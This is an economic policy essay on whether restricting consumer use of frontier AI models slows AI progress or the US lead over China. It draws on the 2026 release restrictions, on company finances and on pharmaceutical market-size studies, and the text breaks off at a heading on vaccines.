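# Does limiting consumer deployment slow frontier AI progress?

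## What the claim says and what would make it true

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, most of them American or Chinese. They sell the public access through apps, websites and subscriptions (consumer deployment), and sell access to businesses and software developers, often through a programming interface (business deployment). They also use the models themselves, including for AI research (internal deployment). Since 2025, American lawmakers and officials have limited, or proposed to limit, who may use these products, for reasons ranging from child safety to national security. Most of these limits do not apply to the training of new models.

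The claim, in its plainest form, is that a country can restrict what the public may use, leave its laboratories alone, and keep its lead over other countries in the most capable models and in the research that produces them. Few people defend this explicitly. Brad Littlejohn, of the think tank American Compass, and Sam Hiner, of the Young People's Alliance, hold a narrow version of it in the Institute for Family Studies' *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China*. Their essay supports the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would require chatbots to check users' ages and would bar minors from AI companions, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. They call the complaint that such a law would hamper innovation "nonsense" and expect the law to help America compete. For wider limits, which would keep adults from general-purpose models, the claim is better treated as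 an assumption behind the policy, since officials who want to restrict access and still stay ahead of other countries need it to be true.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar" until 2026, thinks the claim is false, or at least dangerous. In late June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back the broad release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, two weeks after forcing Anthropic to suspend two of its models. Sacks responded that a pro-innovation policy was how America would win, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Earlier that month, he had put America's lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

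Sacks does not object to every limit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reports that on 13 June, the day after the Anthropic order, he accused the company of recklessness for releasing one of the models at all. He seems to object to restriction as a standing policy. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) recounts that in July he found new support for this view in Kimi K3, a Chinese model that took first place on a ranking of coding ability. Its success is evidence that the American lead is small. But Kimi K3 came out five weeks after the order against Anthropic, and a frontier model takes months to build, so its success can hardly be evidence that access limits narrowed the American lead.

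### Kinds of limit

Much of the disagreement comes from grouping together measures that have little in common. An age limit removes one group of users and leaves the product available to everyone else. After California passed SB 243, a 2025 law regulating AI companions, the companion company Character.AI shut out users under 18, according to *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington. A ban on a product type removes one use of the technology for everyone. The GUARD Act combines the two by banning companions only for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), an announcement from Hawley's office. It was still awaiting a vote of the full Senate at the end of June, according to ITIF's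 *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). Product types are hard to define. Littlejohn and Hiner count ChatGPT in its current form as a companion, and ITIF objects that companion bans often end up covering general chatbots.

Staged release gives a model to a few vetted users first and to the public later. The Information reported that Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, which it shared only with selected partners. The US government had to clear each customer for GPT-5.6, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). *The Good Faith Actor Principle* sorts access to technologies into three levels, controlled, restricted and universal, and describes staged releases as often passing through them in that order. Its author is optimistic that society could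 enjoy most of the creative benefit of frontier AI even if the models stayed at the restricted level permanently. Plain delay is harsher in the short run, because nobody outside the company uses the model and its developer earns nothing from it.

A government could also ban all sales to consumers but still allow sales to companies. Of all the limits, this is the purest test of the claim because it removes only consumers from the market.

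The claim does not cover the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which told Anthropic to deny its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to all foreign nationals, including foreign employees inside the United States. The claim is about rules that do not restrict the laboratory itself, and this order barred some of its staff from using its best model. The order's effect was much wider than its wording because, according to a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and so switched both models off for everyone.

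### Three outcomes

People on both sides also confuse three things that a limit might damage. The first is frontier capability progress, the rate at which the best models, released or not, become more capable. The second is one country's lead, which depends on its rivals' speed as much as on its own. If Chinese developers also slowed, American progress could slow without shrinking the American lead, and the lead could shrink even if American progress sped up. The third is the quality of consumer products: their price, reliability, features and fit to what people want. A rule that made chatbots worse for teenagers would immediately reduce product quality but might never affect the capability of the best models.

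Officials in Washington often use another measure, market share. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) describes an interview in which Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said of winning the race that "the metric is market share". MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reports that Sacks would similarly count it as winning if American technology made up about 80 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in five years' time. By that measure, any rule that cuts sales abroad counts as a loss, whatever happens in the laboratories. Sacks and the defenders of limits can therefore both be right, because a country might keep the best models and researchers while its products lost ground in the world market. Market share may still affect who can pay for research later.

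### How developers make a frontier model

Developers train a frontier model in two long stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous amount of writing and code, and gains general knowledge and skill by doing so. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves and teach it to solve tasks, largely through reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's outputs and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Alongside both stages, researchers run many experiments, most of them small, to decide which changes to design, data or method to include in the next expensive run.

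Frontier AI progress takes compute (the computing capacity used to train and run models), skilled researchers, data, and ideas for using the other three more efficiently. Consumers and researchers compete most directly for compute, because the same chips can train a new model, run experiments, or do inference, which means running a finished model to answer someone's question.

Most of the process could continue without the public. Pretraining a model does not require consumers to have used the previous one. Consumers contribute indirectly, by paying, leaving records of what they asked and how they reacted, exposing faults, and creating demand that gives investors a reason to build data centres. Whether the claim is true depends on how much those contributions matter and how easily a developer could replace them.

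### The exchange of December 2022

The claim is easiest to analyze using a distinction Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, drew between restraining deployment and slowing AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published on 22 December 2022, argued that people who fear catastrophe from AI should think seriously about slowing it. Its definition of slowing included a general loss of speed, such as would follow a decline in AI funding. The next day, Brundage commented on an Effective Altruism Forum post that linked to the essay (peterhartree, 2022). He thought Grace had mixed up several different things, including "increasing restraint on deployment". He would reserve "slowing down AI" for a fall in the rate at which the world's peak or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anybody deploys them.

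Another commenter, Seo Sanghyeon, objected that restraint on deployment would slow the peak too, because it would reduce funding. Seo asked Brundage whether restraint would leave funding intact, whether funding could fall without slowing progress, or whether both steps held and the argument failed for some other reason.

In his reply, Brundage leaned towards the view that funding would survive. He wrote that falling compute costs had driven much of AI's progress and had come mostly from sources other than sales of the most powerful systems: general progress in semiconductors, investment in chips for video games, and less powerful products such as machine translation. Money for researchers and large training runs was "only somewhat tied" to deploying the best models. DeepMind, for example, had been useful to Google through narrower work such as speech synthesis, and Google reportedly treated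 it as a long-term investment. Brundage also thought laboratories could show considerably more restraint without giving up deployment or badly hurting their own interests.

He warned more than once that this might change, and for some developers it has. Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Willison (2026) quotes, says that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball adds that the companies building data centres assume a worldwide market for American AI services. Brundage's description still fits a laboratory inside a company with other large businesses fairly well, but not a company that depends on selling its newest model. Investors' reactions are less clear. Days after the order against Anthropic, Axios (2026) reported a record for the S&P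 500 amid a rally in technology shares, but the same newsletter warned of long-term harm to the finances of the whole American AI industry. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government control over releases created "re-rating pressure", meaning that investors might value the laboratories lower. A few days' movement in a broad share index is weak evidence of how much investment will reach a company like Anthropic, which had only just filed to go public.

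Brundage himself has not adopted the opposing view. According to AInauten's *I worked at OpenAI. Here's how tech companies can prepare*, he argued in the *Guardian* in 2026 that a company that bets on safety and longer development cycles does not automatically lose the race.

Seo asked about deployment in general. A consumer limit leaves business customers in place, so less funding is at stake, and the answer need not be yes or no. Grace complains that arguments about AI often treat any nonzero force as overwhelming. The remedy is to multiply the size of the budget cut by its effect on progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit cuts the research budgets of a country's developers by 10 per cent, and that each 1 per cent cut slows progress by half a per cent. Progress then slows by 5 per cent. In a year those developers make a little under eleven and a half months of progress at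 their old pace, and a lead of six to nine months shrinks by about eighteen days if rivals keep their old pace. To lose six months in one year, the country would have to slow by half.

### Routes that the exchange leaves out

Seo and Brundage discussed money and what it buys. Consumer limits could also affect frontier progress in other ways, some of which would tend to speed it up.

The most familiar route is interaction data, the records of what users ask, how a model replies and how users react. If developers train on these records, having fewer users gives them less material and slows improvement. The loss can compound through a data network effect, in which more users provide more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. This route should push towards slower progress, though its most direct effect is on the quality of consumer products.

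A developer that serves fewer people also learns less from use. Economists call it learning by doing when a producer's costs fall or its quality rises with experience. The developer may not need many users to learn this way, however. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how a small group of customers tests each new Claude model for a few days before launch and shapes the released version. This is a company's account of its own product, and it concerns final adjustments more than peak capability. Still, if a small group supplies most of the useful feedback, staged release sacrifices little of this learning.

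Limiting consumer deployment would free chips for training and experiments, which should speed up research, at least for a year or two. Later it may slow research, because investors paid for the chips expecting demand from users.

Expected demand gives firms a reason to innovate as well as the money to do it. Firms tend to innovate more where they expect larger sales (the market-size effect), so limiting deployment would slow the frontier even at a company with plenty of cash. Competition also motivates firms. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, told Axios that the laboratories' constant leapfrogging had helped drive AI's rapid progress. A rule that holds back every new release would make being first less rewarding, but an age limit would barely affect this motive.

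Limits can also move researchers, in either direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that the June order, which covered even green-card holders, could have a chilling effect on an industry that relies on foreign talent. That would slow American research and might speed up research elsewhere. Littlejohn and Hiner expect the opposite from a ban on AI companions for minors. They argue that researchers follow money, so closing the companion market would send them towards industrial, military and scientific work. Their example is Meta, which spent $14.3 billion to bring in much of the team from the data company Scale AI, but their Institute for Family Studies essay does not show how many of those people work on companions.

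AI companies could replace lost revenue in some ways. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that safeguards build trust and that trust brings users. Dorsey cites a survey in which 81 per cent of people said that laws on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI. If they meant it, well-chosen limits would raise revenue and help progress, but the survey answer is weak evidence that they would pay for a subscription. Governments could also provide money. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. In the forum thread *Elliot Callender's Shortform*, a commenter predicts that if safety fears burst an investment bubble, the national security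 case for AI would grow stronger and the state would probably step in. Public money on that scale would offset much of the funding lost to deployment limits.

Consumer limits could also affect progress through politics, according to the same thread. People who never use a highly capable model may dismiss warnings about it as hype, and so put less pressure on governments to slow development. Consumer limits would then speed up frontier progress, nearly the opposite of what many of their supporters want.

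Foreign rivals affect the American lead more than the speed of the frontier. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the June order undermines the administration's aim of exporting American AI at a time when other governments want their own systems. Losing buyers abroad would narrow the lead in the long run. But restricting public access to a model should help preserve the lead by making it harder for rivals to distill the model (train their own on its outputs).

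## Consumer revenue and the cost of frontier research

Brundage argued in 2022 that sales of the best models had only a loose connection to the money for large training runs. At the time there were hardly any sales to examine. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, describe the market for language models as practically zero when Dario Amodei left OpenAI in early 2021 to start Anthropic. By July 2026 the two companies' combined sales were running at about $100 billion a year. In October Anthropic filed a prospectus, which sets out its finances ahead of a public share sale. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have also come out, so it is now possible to trace how money from customers reaches research.

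OpenAI gets almost half its revenue from consumers, but investors pay for most of its research. Anthropic's sales cover nearly all its costs, including research, but only a small part of those sales is to consumers. Consumer subscriptions therefore don't fund most of the research at either company.

### Who pays

Consumers mostly pay by subscription. Anthropic charges $20 a month for its basic paid plan and $100 or $200 for plans with higher usage limits, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Businesses and developers mostly pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Advertising brings in some money from users who don't pay.

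In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said businesses brought in more than 40 per cent of its revenue and that she expected their share to reach half by the end of the year, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says enterprise revenue has crossed 40% of total sales* (2026). Sacra's profile of OpenAI puts the business share at more than half already by about August, and gives total revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $6.7 billion for the second. Consumers therefore bring in roughly $3 billion a quarter. Advertising revenue is still small. In August it was running at $1 billion a year, or about a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users.

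Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic sells no advertising. In the first nine months of 2026 it took $26.3 billion, or 79 per cent of its revenue, from customers who pay by usage and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Companies buy some of those subscriptions for their staff, so consumers supplied less than 21 per cent of revenue, not counting whatever they spent on extra usage. In the same accounts, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in a year supplied 74 per cent of revenue. The rest came from some 40 million smaller customers, many of them presumably developers and small firms.

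Anthropic has high sales despite its small consumer audience. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast from the research firm Emarketer that 5.4 per cent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6 per cent for ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. The two companies may count sales through cloud providers differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. So a developer can stay at the frontier, and earn more than the owner of the most popular chatbot, mainly by selling to businesses.

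Limiting consumer access might still cost Anthropic more than its consumer revenue. According to Sacra, customers can start with a subscription and spend more as they use the models for more work. Some subscribers will later become business customers, and some business customers build Claude into products for the public.

Google's consumer AI revenue is harder to isolate. Its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, but Google's parent, Alphabet, reports Gemini's consumer revenue in the same totals as search and YouTube. Alphabet can pay for frontier research without selling Gemini subscriptions. It made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and it trains its models on chips of its own design. A ban on consumer chatbots would not affect that income unless the ban also covered the AI features in Google's search engine.

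### What is left after serving customers

An AI developer pays for chips and electricity every time a model answers a question, including questions from free users, whereas a conventional software company can serve one more customer for almost nothing. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at 33 per cent. OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025 and might spend $14.1 billion in 2026.

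Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its total costs at $34 billion, figures that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Using reporting by The Information, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and $9.7 billion of costs, including $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. By these estimates, Anthropic had $1.8 billion of revenue left after inference to put toward its other costs.

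| 2025, billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 4.5 |
| Inference | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Left after inference | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| All other costs | 25.6 | 7.0 |
| Share of other costs that customers covered | 18% | 26% |

The percentages are approximate because the other costs include sales staff and administration as well as research, and because the two OpenAI figures come from different reports. But investors clearly paid for most frontier research at both companies in 2025, which fits Brundage's description well.

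In 2026 Anthropic began covering nearly all of its operating costs with revenue. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, more than seven times the figure for all of 2025, and the operating loss was $1.3 billion. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, so it has used little of its investors' money. OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. In the first quarter it spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned, according to PitchBook (2026), and lost nearly $7 billion.

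These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a complete ban on consumer sales would reduce research budgets if nobody replaced the money. Anthropic roughly breaks even, so a customer group that supplies a given share of its revenue also covers about that share of its costs other than serving. For subscribers that share is at most a fifth, and less without business seats. OpenAI had about $1.9 billion left after serving costs in the first quarter, if the 33 per cent margin applies. Consumers supplied a little over half of this, about $1 billion. OpenAI's other costs were close to $9 billion, so losing all its consumers would have opened a gap equal to about 11 per cent of those costs. This estimate assumes that consumers are as profitable as businesses, but most ChatGPT users pay nothing and still cost money to serve, so the true gap is probably smaller.

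The company with far more consumers would therefore lose a smaller share of its research money, because its customers pay for a smaller share of its research. The earlier example of how much a limit might slow progress used a hypothetical cut of 10 per cent. That figure is about right for OpenAI, but only in the extreme case where all consumer sales stop and investors make up none of the difference.

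Milder limits would cost much less. For comparison, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Cutting off all of these customers would cost Anthropic a quarter to a third as much as losing every subscriber. A rule that removed only minors would surely cost less.

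### What the money buys

Most spending on frontier research goes on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $7 billion on everything except inference in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Research compute made up 45 per cent of MiniMax's costs and 59 per cent of Z.ai's, while staff made up 15 and 23 per cent.

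Anthropic's figures for 2026 combine research compute with the compute that serves customers. Together they came to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than half of its operating expenses. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of this went on capacity rented at short notice, at a much higher price than under the company's multi-year contracts. This expensive compute was the main reason that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A company in that position loses less by turning customers away than its average margin suggests, because it can give up its most expensive chips first.

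Money may also buy less progress in future. Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis that growing revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total supply. It expects this to get harder within a few years, as the top laboratories take up a larger share of all AI chips and their growth comes to depend on how fast the chip industry can expand. If one laboratory's budget were cut then, its competitors would get most of the chips it could no longer buy. This could have little effect on frontier progress, though it could greatly affect the American lead if those competitors were foreign.

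### Ball's case against delay

Dean Ball's argument is about a problem of timing that annual totals can hide. He published *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* in June 2026, while the government was holding back GPT-5.6, and Willison reproduced its two points about money.

Delaying deployment uses up some of the few months a lab has to sell a model before competitors catch up and prices fall, which Ball calls "the narrow window that labs have to make their accounting work".

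Anthropic's accounts give some support for this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Sacra adds that many businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task. However, developers publish accounts for the whole company, not for single models, so outsiders cannot check how quickly any one model pays for itself.

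An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $800 million a month, after serving costs, for six months. Then a rival matches it, and it earns $200 million a month for another six months until its successor replaces it. It earns $6 billion in total, for a profit of $3 billion, and recovers its development cost in just under four months. Now suppose a regulator delays its release by 30 days, the rival still arrives on the original date, and the developer's previous model can earn $300 million a month during the delay.

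| What happens during the 30 days | Earnings lost |
|---|---|
| The developer sells nothing | $800 million |
| Everyone keeps paying for the old model | $500 million |
| Only consumers wait, and they supply half of earnings | $250 million |
| Only consumers wait, and they supply a fifth of earnings | $100 million |
| All rivals wait 30 days too | about $60 million |

Ball is right that a month's delay is expensive. In the first row, it costs more than a quarter of what the model cost to build. But the developer still makes a profit on the new model alone unless the delay lasts nearly four months. Most customers would also keep paying for the old model, as assumed in the second row. If the rule applies only to consumers, the loss is much smaller.

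The last row shows that Ball's argument depends on the good months ending on a fixed date, when they actually end once a competitor catches up. If a rule delays every competitor equally, each developer still gets its six good months, and its main loss is the interest on the delayed money, here 1 per cent of $6 billion. The restrictions of June 2026 affected the two leading American laboratories at the same time but, as Axios pointed out, not their Chinese rivals. The cost of a delay therefore depends heavily on how close the nearest unrestricted competitor is. If American developers lead by six to nine months, as Sacks estimated in June, delaying them all by 30 days would leave most of the good months intact.

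### Data centres and the world market

Ball's second point is that data centres depend on a worldwide market. For example, he says nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

Anthropic is relying on future demand to cover its spending commitments. By early November 2026 it had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September. Its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases. Those customers "can walk at any time", according to the headline of Kahn's (2026) article, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and Kahn warns of severe pressure on profits if demand slows. Anthropic's agreement to rent a SpaceX data centre for $1.25 billion a month can be ended by either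 side with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026). But Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, describes $518 billion of commitments in a September draft of the prospectus as largely impossible to cancel.

A large and lasting fall in demand would therefore badly hurt AI builders, and Ball is right that they need a big market. But his example, in which a government clears each customer individually, is extreme. Most proposals to limit consumer use would leave thousands of businesses free to buy. Even a short list of buyers might bring in more revenue than Ball implies, because Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. However, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and such big customers buy so much because they have many customers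 of their own.

Builders also do not seem to have become less willing to invest after June. The total in the November filing was $377 billion higher than in the September draft, so Anthropic made large new commitments within months of losing the right to sell its two best models to foreigners. Both models were back on sale to at least some customers by then, and a permanent restriction might well have had a different effect.

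### What investors pay for

The usual reply to Ball is that investors do not need current sales because they fund companies for their expected future earnings. A developer can therefore pay for research with capital that it repays much later, or never.

Laboratories have raised money with little or nothing to sell. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, long before it had a product. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in its first year and about $2 billion in the next without releasing anything. MiniMax spent about six times its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent nearly twelve times its revenue in the first half of that year. Investors in all four companies were paying for products and profits that did not yet exist. But these sums are small by the standards of 2026. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent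 a little over $300 million in those periods, which would have covered about three days of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter.

Investors have put the largest sums into companies that already have high sales. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, nearly ten times its revenue for the first half of the year. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, when it told investors that the money would help it serve "the historic demand we are experiencing", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its initial public offering on 19 November brought in about $81 billion, the largest on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's own proceeds may have been somewhat lower, because its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also lists existing shareholders as sellers, and the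 company gets nothing from their shares. Anthropic's three share sales that year totalled about $176 billion, 25 times what its subscribers paid in nine months.

Consumer revenue matters because investors judge future sales largely by present ones. In May, when Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year, investors valued it at $965 billion, or about 20 times its sales. At the offering in November, it was worth about $1.5 trillion and its sales were running at $80 billion a year by Sacra's estimate, a ratio of about 19. These are only two observations, but they suggest that each dollar of lasting annual revenue adds roughly $20 to investors' valuation of the company.

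If that is roughly right, losing consumers would make capital more expensive but not necessarily scarce. Suppose OpenAI had been worth half as much before its March round, in line with losing half its revenue. It would have had to give new investors about 25 per cent of the company, instead of 14, to raise the same $122 billion. If Anthropic had lost a fifth of its value, it would have had to sell about 7 per cent of itself in November instead of 5. Anthropic's owners could easily accept this, and its research budget need not change. OpenAI's existing owners might refuse to sell so much, or new investors might doubt that the company would ever turn a profit. Sacra cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. It will therefore have to raise money repeatedly, so keeping investors' confidence matters more to it than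 any single month's sales.

This is why investors' comments in June 2026 matter more than the cost of the delay itself. In the example above, a month's delay costs $500 million, about 0.05 per cent of a company worth $965 billion. But if investors decide that governments will hold back every future model, permanently lowering profits by 5 per cent, the company loses $48 billion in value at once. Paul Kedrosky, who expected a lower valuation for the laboratories, told Axios that the new controls were "hugely bearish". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, was milder. He supported clear regulation and complained that it is hard to build "when there's a moving target". His objection would apply much less to a fixed rule, such as an age limit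 or a set waiting period, because investors could allow for its cost in advance.

The crash did not come, and five months later the public paid over 50 per cent more for Anthropic than private investors had in May. This is decent evidence that a short restriction does little lasting harm to a company's ability to raise money. It is weaker evidence about permanent controls, since the government soon relaxed these and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the following quarter. Growth had been 144 per cent the quarter before, and the restrictions may have contributed to the slowdown. Mowshowitz offers other explanations, including users' dislike of several Claude models, a strong competing model from OpenAI and a seasonal dip in use.

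### What ChatGPT's launch changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment of several billion dollars in the company. This timing suggests that public enthusiasm attracted the money, but doesn't prove it, because newspapers had reported talks between the two companies in October, before the launch. Later funding could also have been a response to the models' improving abilities, which would have impressed investors even without public use.

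A better reason to credit the launch is that it let anyone try the technology. OpenAI had been selling developers access to GPT-3, an earlier model in the same line, since 2020, with far less excitement. The model behind ChatGPT was better than GPT-3, but the biggest change was public access, which let investors see for themselves what the technology could do and whether people wanted it. The effect also seems to have spread beyond OpenAI. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Anthropic never had a consumer product as popular as ChatGPT, but it was selling to businesses already familiar with ChatGPT.

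If so, consumer deployment once helped AI investment in a way that subscription revenue does not capture, by changing people's minds about how large the market could be. Limiting consumer access in 2022 could have cost the laboratories far more than the few subscriptions they would have lost. It is less clear that the same would be true now, because investors have seen the demand. According to Brookhart and colleagues, Claude Code, a tool for programmers, made Anthropic the clear winner in turning AI models into profit in 2026. Businesses and developers could probably provide the next demonstration of demand without the public. A hundred vetted companies testing a model that nobody else may see would have a harder time convincing the market.

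## What other industries show about market size and innovation

Company accounts show how much consumers pay, but not how much innovation would be lost if they stopped. The best evidence on that comes from medicines, because the market for a drug often grows or shrinks for reasons unrelated to science, such as a baby boom generation growing old.

Economists measure the effect of market size on innovation as an elasticity, the percentage by which innovation changes when the market changes by 1 per cent. Estimates for drugs run from less than 0.1 to about 4. Suppose developers lose 20 per cent of their sales, about what Anthropic would lose if every subscriber left. With an elasticity of 0.25, innovation falls to 0.8 to the power of 0.25, or about 95 per cent of its old level. With an elasticity of 1, it falls by 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 4, it falls to 0.8 to the fourth power, or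 about 41 per cent, so 59 per cent of new products never appear. A country could tolerate the smallest of these losses for years, but the largest would erase a lead of six to nine months in little more than a year.

### Where the 4 comes from

The elasticity of innovation with respect to market size is hard to measure because a good new drug creates much of its own market. Sales and innovation would rise together even if drug companies ignored sales when choosing what to research. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by using only the changes in demand that came from America's changing population.

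"Market Size in Innovation", a 2004 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey to estimate how much each age group spent on each. Holding those spending patterns fixed, they calculated how each category's potential market changed between 1970 and 2000 as the baby boomers aged and incomes shifted. They then counted the new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved in each five-year period. As the boomers left their twenties, the market for young people's drugs shrank and the market for middle-aged people's drugs grew, and approvals of new drugs shifted in the same direction. A potential market 1 per cent larger brought about 4 per cent more new drugs, not counting generic copies. The result was similar for drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States. The findings held up in most of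 their checks, but when they left out antibiotics, the estimate for all non-generic drugs fell to 1.7 per cent and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The 4 measures how new drugs respond to a category's potential market, meaning what people would buy if each age group kept its habits. Using a survey of doctors, Acemoglu and Linn found that actual use of a category also rose by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in its potential market, so new drugs rose roughly one for one with actual use. The true response to actual use may be somewhat stronger, because some of the extra use probably came from the new drugs themselves.

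The 4 per cent figure also mainly measures how companies divide their research among diseases. If the number of middle-aged people grows, a company can move chemists from antibiotics to heart drugs without hiring anyone. Acemoglu and Linn compared drug categories within the same five-year periods, so their result excludes anything that changed research on all drugs at once. Without this adjustment, a market 1 per cent larger was associated with only 0.2 per cent more non-generic drugs and 0.4 per cent more new compounds. Those figures are closer to the AI question of whether total research falls, but they are less reliable because many other things also changed over the thirty years studied.

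### A much smaller estimate

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used sales data from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007. They counted only new chemical entities, compounds never sold before, and estimated what each would earn over its time on the market. To separate the sales that prompt research from the sales that research creates, they relied on revenue changes they could predict from population, deaths from each disease and national income.

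The estimated elasticity of innovation with respect to market size was 0.23 on average when it could differ between types of disease, and 0.10 when it was assumed to be the same for all. At the higher figure, it takes about $2.5 billion of extra lifetime revenue to bring one more drug to market. This is plausible, since developing a drug cost around $800 million to $1 billion at the time and about half of a drug's revenue is spent on making, distributing and marketing it.

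Several things could keep the elasticity below 1. A larger market attracts more competitors, who push down prices and sometimes duplicate each other's research. Companies also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each new drug costs more than the last. Dubois and colleagues add that an elasticity as high as 4 would imply that discovery gets cheaper as companies do more of it, which they do not believe is true of modern drug companies.

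Dubois and colleagues describe the gap between their result and Acemoglu and Linn's as more than tenfold. But they are comparing a response to revenue with a response to a potential market. The gap is about fourfold if both use actual sales. The remaining difference could come from the later period, from the lower prices of drugs outside the United States, or from Dubois and colleagues' stricter definition of a new drug. Most of the other studies they review put the elasticity of new drugs at about 0.5.

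| Estimate | Elasticity | Innovation lost if the market shrinks by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, same for all diseases | 0.10 | 2% |
| Dubois and colleagues, average across diseases | 0.23 | 5% |
| Acemoglu and Linn, new compounds, total over time | 0.41 | 9% |
| Acemoglu and Linn, compared with actual use | about 1 | 20% |
| Acemoglu and Linn, compared with potential market | about 4 | 59% |

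The figure in the bottom row is the wrong one to apply to a loss of sales, although people usually quote it. A range of 0.1 to 1 fits the drug evidence better.

### Vaccines and the last stage of research

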